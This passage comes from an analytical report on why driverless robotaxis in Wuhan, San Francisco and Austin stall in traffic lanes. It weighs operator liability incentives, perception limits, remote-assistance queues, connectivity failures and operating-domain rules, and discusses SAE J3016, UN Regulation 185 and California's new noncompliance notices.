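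Passengers' accounts narrow down the possibilities. According to the Hong Kong news report *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* from HK01, one passenger's car gave a fault warning from the start but drove for more than ten minutes before stopping on an overpass. Another passenger, Mr Lu, was stuck on an overpass between fast-moving lorries and couldn't get through to anyone. After nearly two hours, his car drove itself to the shoulder, so by then, at least, its sensors, steering and motor worked well enough to clear the lane. It isn't known whether a restored link, an instruction from staff or the car's own software set it moving.

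FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that a third passenger pressed the emergency button and spoke to an agent within seconds. The agent blamed a network fault. Since the call got through, mobile coverage can't have failed everywhere, which makes a fault in Baidu's central systems more likely. This evidence is weak, because calls may take a different route from the data the car needs to drive.

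Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that it would publish the results of its investigation. By 23 July neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), and FintecDaily reported on 5 September that Baidu still hadn't. A commentary on a Chinese news portal, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered an instruction to stop on the spot. That fits what customer service told passengers, but the commentary cites no investigation.

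Baidu suspended service across Wuhan the day after the stoppage, and the Chinese authorities stopped issuing new robotaxi licences until they had reviewed the whole industry. Paying passengers could not book rides again until August, and then only in some outlying districts. FintecDaily gives a peak of 20 trips per car per day, so 400 cars could have lost nearly a million trips over four months without service. In China, at least, a developer now has a strong commercial reason to prevent a mass stall.

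### The dispute over connectivity in San Francisco

Waymo gave two explanations for its slow replies during the blackout of December 2025. Two days later, a spokesperson said that the scale of the power cut and "its impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations. In *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*, published in The San Francisco Standard, Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025) wrote that this seemed to support engineers' guess that lost mobile service had cut cars off from remote staff. Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected the same. In its January filing to the state regulator, Waymo instead blamed the number of requests.

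Both explanations can be true. If a weak signal slows the pictures from a car, the agent takes longer over each request and the backlog grows.

Still, the volume of requests was probably the larger problem. A car with no signal can't send a request, so a complete loss of coverage would have reduced the number reaching Waymo, but the company recorded a surge. The filing's account was also less flattering to Waymo, because too many requests means that it had too few people or a bad rule, whereas poor connectivity shifts blame to the power cut and the phone companies. But an operator hoping to expand might rather admit to a staffing problem than say that its cars could lose contact in the next earthquake.

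The timing doesn't show which explanation is right. Mobile masts often have backup batteries that last a few hours, so coverage could have worsened late in the afternoon, as requests surged. The city's 311 line received its first complaint about a stalled Waymo at about 2:30 pm, from the junction of Divisadero Street and Geary Boulevard, where the signal was dark. That was more than two hours before the surge, so a long queue probably didn't cause that stall. One passenger told Fortune that his Waymo kept moving through a quieter part of the city during the outage, which fits either explanation.

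The cars' records could show whether a delay came from the connection or from the queue for an agent. If a request left a car at 5:10 pm, reached the company a second later and waited four minutes for an agent, the delay came from the queue, but if the request took four minutes to reach the company, it came from the connection.

### Flat batteries on the Fourth of July

A robotaxi can also stall because its battery runs out, even when its connection works and nothing in the scene confuses it. Nearly 100,000 people gathered for fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge on 4 July 2026, according to Lautier's *Des robotaxis Waymo à court de batterie bloquent San Francisco*. Afterwards, traffic barely moved in the Presidio, the parkland beside the bridge, and some Waymo cars ran out of power in the road. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports dozens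 of stranded cars, while SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) puts the number affected at around a dozen. The higher figure may include cars that still had power but were stuck in traffic.

Waymo's staff and the local authorities took several hours to get into the jam and remove the cars, according to Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*. Waymo said that unplanned road closures had added to the congestion. In Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home*, bystanders describe other Waymos, whose batteries still had power, making mistakes and backing up traffic for blocks.

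An electric car's computers, sensors and heating keep drawing power while it stands still. Suppose, for illustration, that they use 3 kilowatts and a full battery holds 90 kilowatt-hours. Three hours in a jam would then use 9 kilowatt-hours, a tenth of the battery. A car that entered the jam with 10% charge would run out there, while one with 20% could still drive out. An operator can prevent such stalls by charging its cars earlier on busy nights, but it loses some fares by doing so, and much of the benefit goes to the people who would otherwise be stuck behind a stalled car. A car could also pull over while it still had some charge left.

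Neither better perception nor more lenient treatment of crashes would have got the cars moving again. Waymo had already reduced its service near the waterfront and sent a representative to the city's emergency centre that night. Mayor Daniel Lurie thought these measures were far from enough. He asked the state to require operators to move a stuck car out of a traffic lane at once, adjust routes and service areas in real time, share data on stuck cars with local agencies, and prove that they can handle large crowds.

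### Stopping in lane is still a choice

A server failure explains why many cars lose contact at once, but the developer decides beforehand what they do next. In the earlier example, a blocked lane costs $20 a minute in total, of which the operator bears $2, and a crash costs $10 million. If pulling over without help carries a 5 in a million chance of a crash, its expected cost is $50. The city would then want the car to pull over if it would otherwise block the lane for more than two and a half minutes, while an operator counting only its own costs would leave it there for up to 25 minutes.

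The screens in the Wuhan cars told passengers to expect staff in five minutes. On these numbers, a five-minute stop costs the city $100 but the operator only $10, so the operator has no reason to risk pulling over. Its incentives could therefore have favoured stopping in the lane, provided that help came within five minutes. That may be realistic for one broken car, but not for a hundred at once. For a stop of nearly two hours, pulling over would be better even for the operator, so blame and cost can't justify a stop that long. More likely, nobody had planned properly for so many cars failing together.

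The example's sums leave out the risk that another vehicle hits the stopped car. Stopping in the middle lane of a fast ring road is dangerous, and 凤凰网科技 reports several rear-end collisions in Wuhan, although police said nobody was hurt. Pulling over can also be far more dangerous than the example assumes. In 2023, a Cruise car dragged a woman while pulling over.

Developers also have to build and test this ability before an outage. As with hiring more remote assistants, the operator would pay for the work while others got most of the benefit, so it may not invest unless it expects to lose its licence or months of fares after an outage.

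Regulation could make this decision for the operator. According to 凤凰网科技, a draft of China's mandatory safety standard for automated driving required cars to use their own systems to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance. The authorities have since approved the standard, which is due to take effect on 1 July 2027 (唐 and 周, 2026, *自动驾驶系统安全要求国家标准发布*). If the final text keeps that requirement, developers will have to make their cars cope without the connection, even where stopping in the lane would be cheaper.

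## Limits of the operating domain and rules on where a car may stop

Even a robotaxi with a good connection and no faults may have to end a trip if conditions move outside its operational design domain, for instance if the rain gets heavier than its developer designed it to handle. The rules let developers decide much of what the car does next, including where it may stop.

### Reaching the edge of the domain

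The vocabulary comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), an engineering standard that sets out the levels of driving automation. Its latest edition appears to date from April 2021. A domain's geographic limits are easy to check, because the car can compare its position with a map of the approved area and never plan a route beyond it. Weather limits are harder to check, because weather changes during a trip and heavy rain impairs some of the sensors the car would use to measure it.

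A car doesn't always have to stop when it crosses a limit of its operating domain. Under J3016, the driving system determines whether a brief change, such as a squall, requires a response. For example, the standard describes a motorway feature that needs visible lane lines. If the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature can follow the map or the vehicle ahead, but if they stay faded, it prompts the driver to take over. The developer decides how long the feature can continue without clear lines, which is another judgement about acceptable risk.

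A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so when it leaves its operating domain or has a serious failure, its system must perform what the standard calls the fallback and reach a minimal risk condition. In the standard's example, a driverless car in a city centre develops a fault, turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and calls for help. The system may drive outside its domain while it does this, perhaps at reduced speed. A car that meets a cloudburst on a bridge therefore needn't stop on the bridge, and if it does, the domain limit explains only why the trip ended, not the choice of stopping place.

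Kröger and Brettin list the domain's border as one of three groups of causes, but that border is hard to define. They place local heavy rain and fog banks among the failures inside the domain, yet later describe a car that re-enters its domain once the rain has stopped. Either can be right, because some developers include heavy rain in their domain and others don't.

### Who draws the boundary

In California, the developer proposes the operating domain and the DMV approves it. Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities regulator that the DMV already publishes a description of each company's domain. It opposed a further duty to disclose later changes and a proposal that operators file a new attestation when a change materially affects their passenger safety plans.

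Waymo decides for itself where its cars are ready to drive. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the company's guidelines for that decision, which are based on an assessment of the risk that remains in each new deployment.

A car can therefore stop at the edge of its operating domain for technical, legal or commercial reasons. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car can drive safely in rain of up to 30 millimetres an hour. Its developer has enough test data to prove this only up to 20, so the DMV approves 20. The developer then sets its cars to stop at 15, because it would rather lose some rides than risk a crash.

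| Rain, millimetres an hour | Why the car stops | What would keep it going |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | It can't drive safely | Better sensors or software |
| 25 | It has no permission | More testing and a new approval |
| 17 | The developer prefers to stop | A different view of the costs |

In all three cases, a bystander would see the same stopped car with its hazard lights on. Even the legal limit is partly a commercial choice, since the developer could have paid for more testing in the rain. A stop at the edge of the operating domain therefore doesn't, by itself, favour either liability incentives or limits of perception and planning as the explanation for stalls.

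### Storms and dark signals

The storm stops in Austin are a good test because the robotaxis pulled over as designed but still partly blocked traffic. Tandon and colleagues add that a police officer had to intervene and the obstruction limited how far ahead other drivers could see. Stopping may have been sound, since careful people also pull over in bad storms. But choosing a spot that blocked part of a ramp was a separate decision, and no rain limit required it. An outsider would need to know the rain limit and how hard it was raining to tell which row of the table the cars belonged in.

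Storms, like blackouts, affect a whole fleet at once. The first few cars may find space at the kerb, but later ones have to stop wherever space is left. Kröger and Brettin warn that a road shoulder may not have room for several vehicles from one fleet.

An operator can avoid the problem by calling its cars in before the storm arrives. Suppose 100 cars each earn $30 an hour, and there is a 30% chance that rain will exceed their limit in the next hour. If it does, 20 of them will block a lane for half an hour. At the earlier figure of $20 a minute for a blocked lane, that would cost everyone $12,000, or an expected $3,600. Calling the cars in costs $3,000 in fares, so it's worth doing if the fares roughly match what the rides are worth. But the operator bears only a tenth of the cost of blocked lanes, an expected $360, so it would keep the cars out. If the rain then exceeded their limit, the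 cars would stall because of the operator's incentives, even though the forecast was good enough to justify calling them in.

Waymo says it designed its cars to cross dark signals, so by its account the dark signals of 20 December 2025 were not a domain limit, and no technical or legal limit required the cars to wait. The closest entry in Kröger and Brettin's list is a hazard that the designers foresaw but that exceeded the values they had assumed.

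An operating domain could include a limit on how long a car waits for remote assistance. If Waymo had set that limit at, say, 60 seconds, the queue for assistance that evening would have taken the cars outside their domain, and they would have had to perform a fallback instead of waiting at the junction. That would have helped only if the fallback cleared the lane.

### Moving off again

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), as Kröger and Brettin quote it, allows a fully automated vehicle to leave a minimal risk condition only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause has gone. An international standard that they cite always requires a person to take part. If a storm stopped 50 robotaxis under that standard and each restart took 30 seconds of an assistant's time, one assistant would need 25 minutes to release them all,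 and some cars could still be parked long after the road had dried.

Kröger and Brettin argue that moving a stopped car can be riskier than leaving it where it is. If a faulty car tries to move from a motorway lane to the shoulder, it may lose its link to the operator halfway, or the fault may make it swerve into a faster lane. Other drivers who have got used to it standing still may not expect it to move. Even a car with no fault, waiting on the shoulder for rain to stop, may be safer staying there than pulling out into fast traffic afterwards. In cities, where speeds are lower, they would have the operator try to clear the lane unless a fault makes moving more dangerous.

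These are informed judgements. The diagram that ranks the options uses made-up risk levels, and the detailed scenarios came from two brainstorming sessions with at most eight people. They help identify what can go wrong, but an operator can't use them to decide how long to leave a car in a lane.

Kröger and Brettin think that if a car can drive on a road but can't stop there at an acceptable risk, the road should probably be outside its operating domain. Applied strictly, this rule would keep robotaxis off elevated roads with no shoulder, like those where some of Baidu's cars stopped in Wuhan, and perhaps off narrow streets with parked cars on both sides. Developers would lose a lot of territory, but they would also have a strong reason to find better places to stop, because they could then regain some of it.

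### A standard without a floor

Under J3016, a level 3 system drives the car but needs a person ready to take over when prompted. A level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help, and driverless taxis rely on that ability. According to the standard, this may involve "automatically bringing the vehicle to a stop within its current travel path", leaving the lane, or driving back to a depot. The response depends on the failure, the operating domain, and the conditions at the time.

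Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who commented on the blackout, thinks the definition of level 4 becomes circular if the minimal risk condition is whatever stop the system can manage. In a 2022 post for Stanford CIS, he considers a system whose design allows it to stop only in its own lane. Such a system would always reach its minimal risk condition and so qualify as level 4. But a car that brakes in its lane when the driver fails to take over has long been the standard illustration of level 3, so the difference between the levels disappears.

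Smith proposes splitting the term in two. The attainable condition is the best stop the driving system can reach, given everything that has gone wrong. The expected condition is the stop it should reach given the state of the street and the rest of the vehicle, ignoring any defect in the driving system. He illustrates this with three cases.

| What happens | Attainable stop | Expected stop |
|---|---|---|
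| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | In the lane | In the lane |
| A blizzard or crash makes a narrow road impassable | In the lane | In the lane |
| A deer destroys critical sensors | In the lane | On the shoulder |

The driving system failed only in the deer case, because a working one could have reached the shoulder. To meet the expected condition, the car must at least stop outside an active travel lane, unless the street or the rest of the vehicle prevents it. A developer that didn't fit adequate backup power couldn't use its absence to justify a lower standard.

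After the blackout, Smith applied the argument to robotaxis waiting for remote assistance. A car that keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits is level 4, but one that simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not is arguably level 3.

This is a doubtful reading of the current standard. J3016 treats remote assistance as separate from the fallback, and in one of its examples, a level 4 car stops for an object in its lane. A remote assistant sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. A human driver would probably have driven on, so under the standard a car can stop needlessly, wait for help and still be level 4. But the example doesn't specify how long the assistant took to respond. It is much harder to accept that a car can manage without a person if it blocks a junction for half an hour.

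The label matters because level 3 assumes that somebody is ready to take over driving. Waymo's remote assistants only answer questions and can't take over. Putting such cars at level 3 would imply either different staffing or a system that leaves the lane before it waits.

Smith acknowledges that the driving system is hard to separate from the rest of the vehicle. For example, a brake actuator (the part that applies the brakes) could belong to either. In a robotaxi that a company builds from scratch, the two may be so closely integrated that the developer could blame almost any failure on the vehicle to excuse the stop.

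Under the present definition, the purpose of a stop must be to reduce the risk of a crash, so stopping in the middle lane of a fast ring road might not qualify. But the definition includes no other harm, such as delays to the traffic behind the car or to a patient in an ambulance. An operator that ignored those delays when it set its stopping threshold could ignore them here too and still meet the standard.

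### When stopping in the lane is right

A car that has lost its sensors on one side can't detect a cyclist there. If it steers towards the kerb, it may hit the cyclist, or it may strike the kerb, damage a wheel and end up blocking the road at an angle. Pulling over can also cause serious harm when the system fails to detect what is around or under the car, as in Cruise's 2023 crash, when the car dragged a pedestrian trapped beneath it.

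Suppose a car whose sensors have failed has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 million crash if it pulls over, an expected cost of $1,000. Staying in the lane costs $20 a minute in blocked traffic and $5 a minute in expected rear-end crashes. The car should stay put unless help will take more than 40 minutes. If its sensors were working and the chance of a crash were 1 in 10 million, pulling over would have an expected cost of $1, less than the cost of staying in the lane for three seconds.

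A rule that every car must leave the lane would therefore be dangerous. Smith doesn't propose such a rule. He would still have a damaged car make the safest stop it can, and he stresses that calling the result a failure doesn't necessarily condemn the system. But the label could become dangerous if regulators fined operators for every failure, because a developer could then protect its record by having cars with impaired sensors drive to the kerb. Counting these failures and asking why the car had no backup sensors would be safer than punishing the stop itself.

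### What the United Nations rules require

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum that sets vehicle standards adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One set, UN Regulation No. 185, applies in countries that belong to a 1958 agreement on vehicle approval and haven't opted out. The United States and China don't belong to that agreement. A parallel technical regulation covers countries in a separate agreement, but they have to write it into their own law.

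Both texts rely more on a safety case and on monitoring cars in use than on pass-or-fail tests. In a safety case, the manufacturer argues from evidence that its system is safe. The law firm Sidley noted that the draft technical regulation set no quantitative performance requirements.

The new rules use the term "mitigated" risk condition instead of "minimal" risk condition. The new term describes more accurately what a stop achieves, but the change doesn't add a minimum standard. The *ADS guidance and interpretation document* from GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises a proposed explanation of the fallback requirement. The regulation sets out when a car must reach the condition, but not how or where. Under the proposal, the car should come to a complete stop with the parking brake on, and examples of acceptable end states range from stopping in the nearest parking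 space to stopping in the lane.

The draft regulation's requirement about unreasonable disruption to traffic could also limit lane-blocking stops. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) describes a British proposal to clarify that a car may still do normal things that cause others to adjust their speed, such as joining from a slip road or waiting to turn. If authorities applied the requirement to fallback stops as well, it would partly serve the purpose of Smith's floor, though they would have to decide how many minutes of blocked road are unreasonable. The working group left remote assistance for later, so a car that stops to wait for a remote answer may not fall under the fallback rules at all.

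The reporting rules show the effect of not defining where a car may stop. Manufacturers must report when a system fails to reach the condition when it needs to. In an April 2026 paper to the working group, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE pointed out that this requirement does not cover a car that reaches the condition in an unsafe place, or one that comes into conflict with other traffic while it is there. The draft did not define an unsafe place. Under that requirement, a robotaxi that stops across a ramp counts as having reached the condition, as does one that parks in a side street, whether a broken sensor, a rain limit or a developer's fear of blame made it stop.

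## Evidence that could tell the explanations apart

A robotaxi may stall because it has misread the street, is following a cautious rule or is waiting for an answer from a remote operator. A bystander can't tell these causes apart, but each should produce a different pattern across many stalls and leave different traces in the cars' records.

### What each explanation predicts

The table counts stalls per mile driven, so that a bigger fleet doesn't look worse merely because it drives more.

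| Explanation | When stalls cluster | If the fleet grows | If stopping costs the operator more | If the software improves | What the logs would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame rewards stopping | In mildly doubtful scenes, and after regulators punish a wrong move | Little change | Fewer stalls | Fewer, if risk estimates fall below the limit | A safe path with a fair risk estimate, rejected |
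| Limits of perception and planning | In unusual scenes and at particular corners | Little change | Little change at first | Fewer stalls | A safe path missed, or its risk overstated |
| Too little remote help | When many cars ask at once | More stalls, unless staff numbers keep up | Fewer, if the operator hires | Fewer, if cars ask less often | A request waiting in a queue |
| Lost connection or system fault | All at once, on unrelated streets | Rare events that strand more cars | Fewer, if the operator pays for backups | Fewer, if cars can finish alone | Messages sent but never received |
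| Limits of the operating domain | In bad weather or at the boundary | Little change until kerb space runs out | Fewer, if the limit was a commercial choice | Fewer, if the limits widen | A recorded limit crossed |

Blame and poor perception are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because under both, cars stall in doubtful scenes whatever the size of the fleet. They differ in how stalls should change when stopping gets more expensive, and in what the planner should have worked out before the car stopped. The response to penalties becomes less informative over time, because a developer that pays more for stalls will also spend more on perception. If stalls fell within days of a new penalty, before engineers could have improved perception, the developer had probably changed the stopping threshold. A fall a year later could come from a changed threshold or from better perception.

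A shortage of remote help would produce the most distinctive pattern, a sudden jump in the stall rate instead of a gradual rise as the fleet grows. In the earlier queue example, 70 agents could clear 140 requests a minute and received 130. If the fleet grew by a fifth and the staff didn't, 156 requests would arrive each minute and a backlog would build.

### New penalties, same cars

The cleanest test would make stops more expensive for developers without changing the cars. California came close to this on 1 July 2026, when the main duties under AB 1777, a 2024 state law, took effect alongside the DMV's new regulations.

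Police can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when they see its car break a traffic law. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers, hands it to staff who come to the scene, or sends it to the company. The company must forward it to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer asks for a priority review because the driving seemed to put someone at risk of injury. A company that misses the deadline can lose its permit or have it restricted.

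The notice carries no set fine. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for a legislative hearing, adds that police don't have to send the department a copy, so the department depends on companies to hand over the complaints against them. (The briefing dates the notices from 1 January, but the department's memo gives 1 July.) A notice does lead to a review. Jacobs reports in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis* that the department says it may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a company that can't fix the problem.

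A company can also receive a notice for a stopped car. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the notices as a way to deal with moving violations, but California's *Vehicle Code section 38752* covers any alleged violation of the code or of a local traffic ordinance, including blocking traffic without good reason. An officer has to see the violation, however, so a stall that clears before the police arrive does not lead to a notice.

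The rules on emergency crews are more exact. Under the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, companies must staff a dedicated phone line whenever their cars are on public roads, and answer it within 30 seconds. Crews near a car must also be able to reach staff within 30 seconds through a voice link in the vehicle. Whoever answers must know the car's situation, and the company's staff must be able to immobilise the car, let the crew move it or move it as the crew directs. When officials declare an emergency area, the company has two minutes to order its fleet to leave or avoid it. None of these rules sets a deadline for getting a stalled car out of the lane.

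The regulations also give the department milder sanctions than suspension and revocation, which used to be its only options. It can now cut a company's fleet, hours or territory, keep its cars off certain types of road, or require a person in the car.

These rules can move the stopping threshold either way, because they can penalize both waiting and going. In the earlier example, creeping past three people in jackets carried a crash risk of 3.3 in a million, an expected cost of $33, while waiting cost the operator $20, so the car waited. Say each blocked lane now brings a 1 in 100 chance of a notice, and the operator would pay $5,000 to avoid one. Waiting then costs $70, so the car goes. But if creeping past means crossing a solid line, and that carries the same chance of a notice, going costs $83 and the car waits, as it did before the law. The incentive explanation predicts fewer stalls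 where the way round is lawful and little change where it isn't, so a count that combines the two could hide the effect.

San Francisco's parking fines suggest that small penalties may not change companies' behavior much. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo received 8,309 parking tickets there between January 2025 and 17 July 2026 and paid $957,008, or about $115 each. The rate rose from about 11 a day in 2025 to about 21 a day in 2026. Illegal parking isn't stalling, and the number of trips may have grown just as quickly. Still, a company can treat a $115 fine as the price of a convenient pickup spot, but it can't treat the loss of a permit that way.

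Neither the DMV nor the utilities commission seems to have published a count of notices or stalls for the period since July, so the evidence comes from news reports. During the holiday gridlock on 4 July, three days after the rules took effect, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the fireworks show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a disabled Waymo at Lake and Arguello streets that left a line of other robotaxis sitting behind it while human drivers slowly realised that they had to overtake. The new rules didn't prevent stalls that night, but the crowd was exceptional, and nobody knows how the same fleet would have coped under the old rules.

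A fair comparison needs cities where the same company runs the same software but the law didn't change. Phoenix, Austin and Miami, where Waymo also operates, are candidates. They can have penalties for robotaxis as long as the rules stayed the same in July. Austin has ticketed Waymo 83 times, mostly for one parking habit, according to Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026), and Jacobs mentions that Arizona already has rules of its own.

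Suppose stalls in San Francisco fell from 5 to 3.5 per 10,000 miles between spring and autumn, while those in Phoenix fell from 4 to 3.2. New software could account for a drop of 0.8 in both cities, and California's rules could account for the remaining 0.7 in San Francisco. An analyst should repeat the calculation without the holiday, so that one bad night doesn't determine the result, and should use only figures from April 2025 onwards, because the commission's earlier figures included stops that needed no help.

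The figures for Phoenix would be hard to get, because the stoppage event is a Californian measure. The DMV's count of immobilised cars has no earlier period to compare with, because until this year the department learned of such cases only from social media and news reports, according to the California State Assembly briefing. Developers also had nearly two years' notice of AB 1777, so some may have changed their cars long before July. On 8 July federal regulators wrote to developers across the country about blocked emergency crews, as Fischer described, which put pressure on developers in the comparison cities within a week.

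A more serious difficulty is that Californian penalties can change behaviour elsewhere. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of the cars had entered a closed work zone near Burlingame and another had tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states as well. Its cars had used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, and three of those five were outside California (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

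If Waymo responded to the July rules in the same way, by changing one setting for every city, San Francisco and Phoenix would improve together. The comparison would then show no effect even if the penalties had caused the whole improvement. Researchers could add companies that have no driverless cars in California, though their technology differs. They could also measure how often stalls begin separately from how long they last. The 30-second phone line should shorten stalls that Californian crews report without changing how many start, whereas a higher stopping threshold would reduce the number that start.

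The freeway ban allows a test in the opposite direction, because it suddenly increased the penalty for proceeding when a car should have stopped. If blame drives caution, Waymo's cars should have stalled more often on ordinary streets in all 13 areas in the following weeks. To return to freeways, Waymo has to show the department that its cars can detect and respond to work zones and emergency vehicles. It could do that by improving recognition, which wouldn't add stalls, or by making the cars stop whenever they see a cone, which would.

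California had a chance to run a similar test in August 2023. Cruise's cars had frozen at junctions and blocked emergency crews, and one had collided with a fire engine. The DMV only had the legal power to suspend or revoke Cruise's permit, so it persuaded the company to halve its fleet. Half as many cars would block about half as many streets even if they drove the same way, so only the number of blockages per mile could have shown whether their driving had changed. Cruise lost its permit that October, which left too little time to measure this.

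### New software, same penalties

If better software reduced stalls while the law did not change, that would seem to favour the technical explanation. Waymo's update after the San Francisco blackout looks like a good case, since the company announced it within days and no new penalty came with it.

But the update may have changed both the cars' estimate of the risk and how they act on it. In its account of the blackout, Waymo wrote that it was giving the cars "specific power outage context" so that they could navigate "more decisively". That context can change the estimate, but a car can also act more decisively at the same estimate, by accepting more risk or crossing without approval.

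Information about an outage could change the car's estimate considerably, even with the same cameras. Suppose a car sees no light at a junction on an ordinary day, when one signal in 10,000 is dead and the camera misses a working light once in 100,000 approaches. The chance that the light is working, and possibly red, is then about 1 in 11, so it makes sense for the car to ask somebody. If half the signals in the area are out, that chance falls to about 1 in 100,000. A car that knows about the outage therefore has good reason to cross, even if its developer is no more willing to take risks than before.

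On the other hand, Waymo told the state regulator that the cars already recognised most dead signals that day. Many therefore needed permission to cross more than they needed information. The update also changed when the cars had to request permission.

Waymo could separate the two effects by running old recordings through four versions of the software, with and without the outage information, and with the old and new rules on asking. Suppose the version with neither change stalls at 40 of every 1,000 dark signals. Adding only the information cuts that to 25, changing only the rule cuts it to 12, and doing both cuts it to 8. The separate reductions of 15 and 28 add up to 43, but the two changes together prevent only 32 stalls, because some stalls can be prevented by either change. An outsider who knows only that stalls fell from 40 to 8 can't tell which change prevented more of them.

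Evidence of cars crossing when they should have stopped would also help. Better information should reduce both needless stops and dangerous crossings, while a higher threshold for stopping should reduce stops but allow more dangerous crossings. If near misses at dark signals rose after the update, the cars were probably taking more risk. In January 2026 a driver for Uber and Lyft told Axios that he had seen Waymos cutting people off and veering across lanes (*Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*). This is weak evidence because he competes with robotaxis, spoke while his union was campaigning for tighter rules, and wasn't describing dark signals.

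### Replaying the stop

The records of a single stall can be more informative than a city's monthly stall count. An engineer can replay the sensor data through the same version of the software and list the paths the planner evaluated, the risk it assigned to each and why it rejected them. Independent drivers who haven't been told how long the car waited can watch the footage and mark when they would have gone.

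| What the replay finds | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| No safe and lawful path existed | None needed: a human driver would have waited too |
| A safe path existed, but the planner never considered it | A planning limit |
| The planner considered it and greatly overstated the risk | A perception or prediction limit |
| The planner estimated the risk fairly and rejected the path anyway | A low stopping threshold |
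| The path was within the limit, but a rule required approval | The rule, and the speed of the reply |

The engineer could then change one thing at a time. If correcting the labels on the people and vehicles gets the car moving, the perception error was enough to cause the stop. If raising the risk limit gets it moving with the original labels, the limit was enough to cause the stop. Some stalls will respond to either change, so a good study would report a range for each cause instead of making the shares add up to 100%.

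As in the crowd-navigation studies, recorded people can't react to the car, so a replay exaggerates the danger of driving ahead in the crowded scenes where freezing is most likely. A simulator understates that danger if its simulated people give way too easily.

Reviewers should first try the method on stalls whose cause they already know. In 2023, activists immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, according to the California State Assembly briefing. If a replay attributed those stops to a low risk limit or a lost signal, reviewers should not trust the method with harder cases.

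Regulators don't automatically get the data needed to tell the explanations apart. The California DMV requires a data recorder that stores sensor information for the 30 seconds before a collision, so a car that blocks a junction for an hour without a collision need not leave any such record. After a notice of noncompliance, the department may request video, the car's speed, its distance from things in its path, and the braking and steering commands. These could show whether the car had room to pass, but not how the planner scored the gap. Without that score, a regulator can't tell whether the risk estimate was too high or the limit on acceptable risk was low.

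### A thousand confirmation requests

When a car requests confirmation from remote assistance before going, the answer gives a rough check on whether the car is too cautious. Suppose assistants approved 980 of 1,000 such requests unchanged. The cars' plans were right 98% of the time but the cars waited anyway, which would suggest excess caution unless the assistants prevented serious harm in the other 20 cases.

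At the earlier figure of $20 a minute for a blocked lane, a six-second reply costs $2 in total across everyone affected, so the 1,000 requests cost $2,000, excluding wages. To break even, each of the 20 corrections must be worth $100, which is the value of removing a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 million crash. If each correction removed a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a crash, together they were worth $200,000, and the company should keep asking. If each only steered a car into a slightly better lane, a benefit of $5, together they were worth $100, and the requests wasted nearly all of the $2,000.

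If replies take ten minutes each, the same requests cost $200,000, which cancels the whole benefit of preventing twenty 1 in 1,000 chances of a crash. A rule worth a hundred times its cost in the morning could therefore have no net benefit by the evening if replies slow down that much.

If an operator bears a tenth of the cost of a blocked lane, 1,000 quick replies cost it only $200, so it gains from asking whenever a correction saves it more than $10. Incentives matter when a correction saves between $10 and $100, because the operator then wants the cars to ask even though the city would prefer them to go.

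It also matters which requests contained the 20 mistakes. Suppose the car records its confidence at each request. If all 20 mistakes fall among the 200 requests with the lowest confidence, the developer could stop the car from asking for help in the other 800 cases without losing any corrections. The rule caused the delay in those 800 cases, since the car would have acted correctly without help. If the mistakes are spread evenly, with four in the 200 lowest-confidence requests and 16 in the rest, the car's confidence doesn't predict its mistakes. The limit is then technical, because the developer can't reduce the number of requests without letting mistakes through.

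But a sample of 1,000 is too small to justify dropping the checks. Even if none of the 800 confident requests needed correcting, the true correction rate could be as high as about 1 in 270 (at 95% confidence). When a correction is worth $10,000 and a reply costs $2, asking saves money if more than 1 request in 5,000 needs correcting. Ruling out a rate that high would take about 15,000 requests with no corrections.

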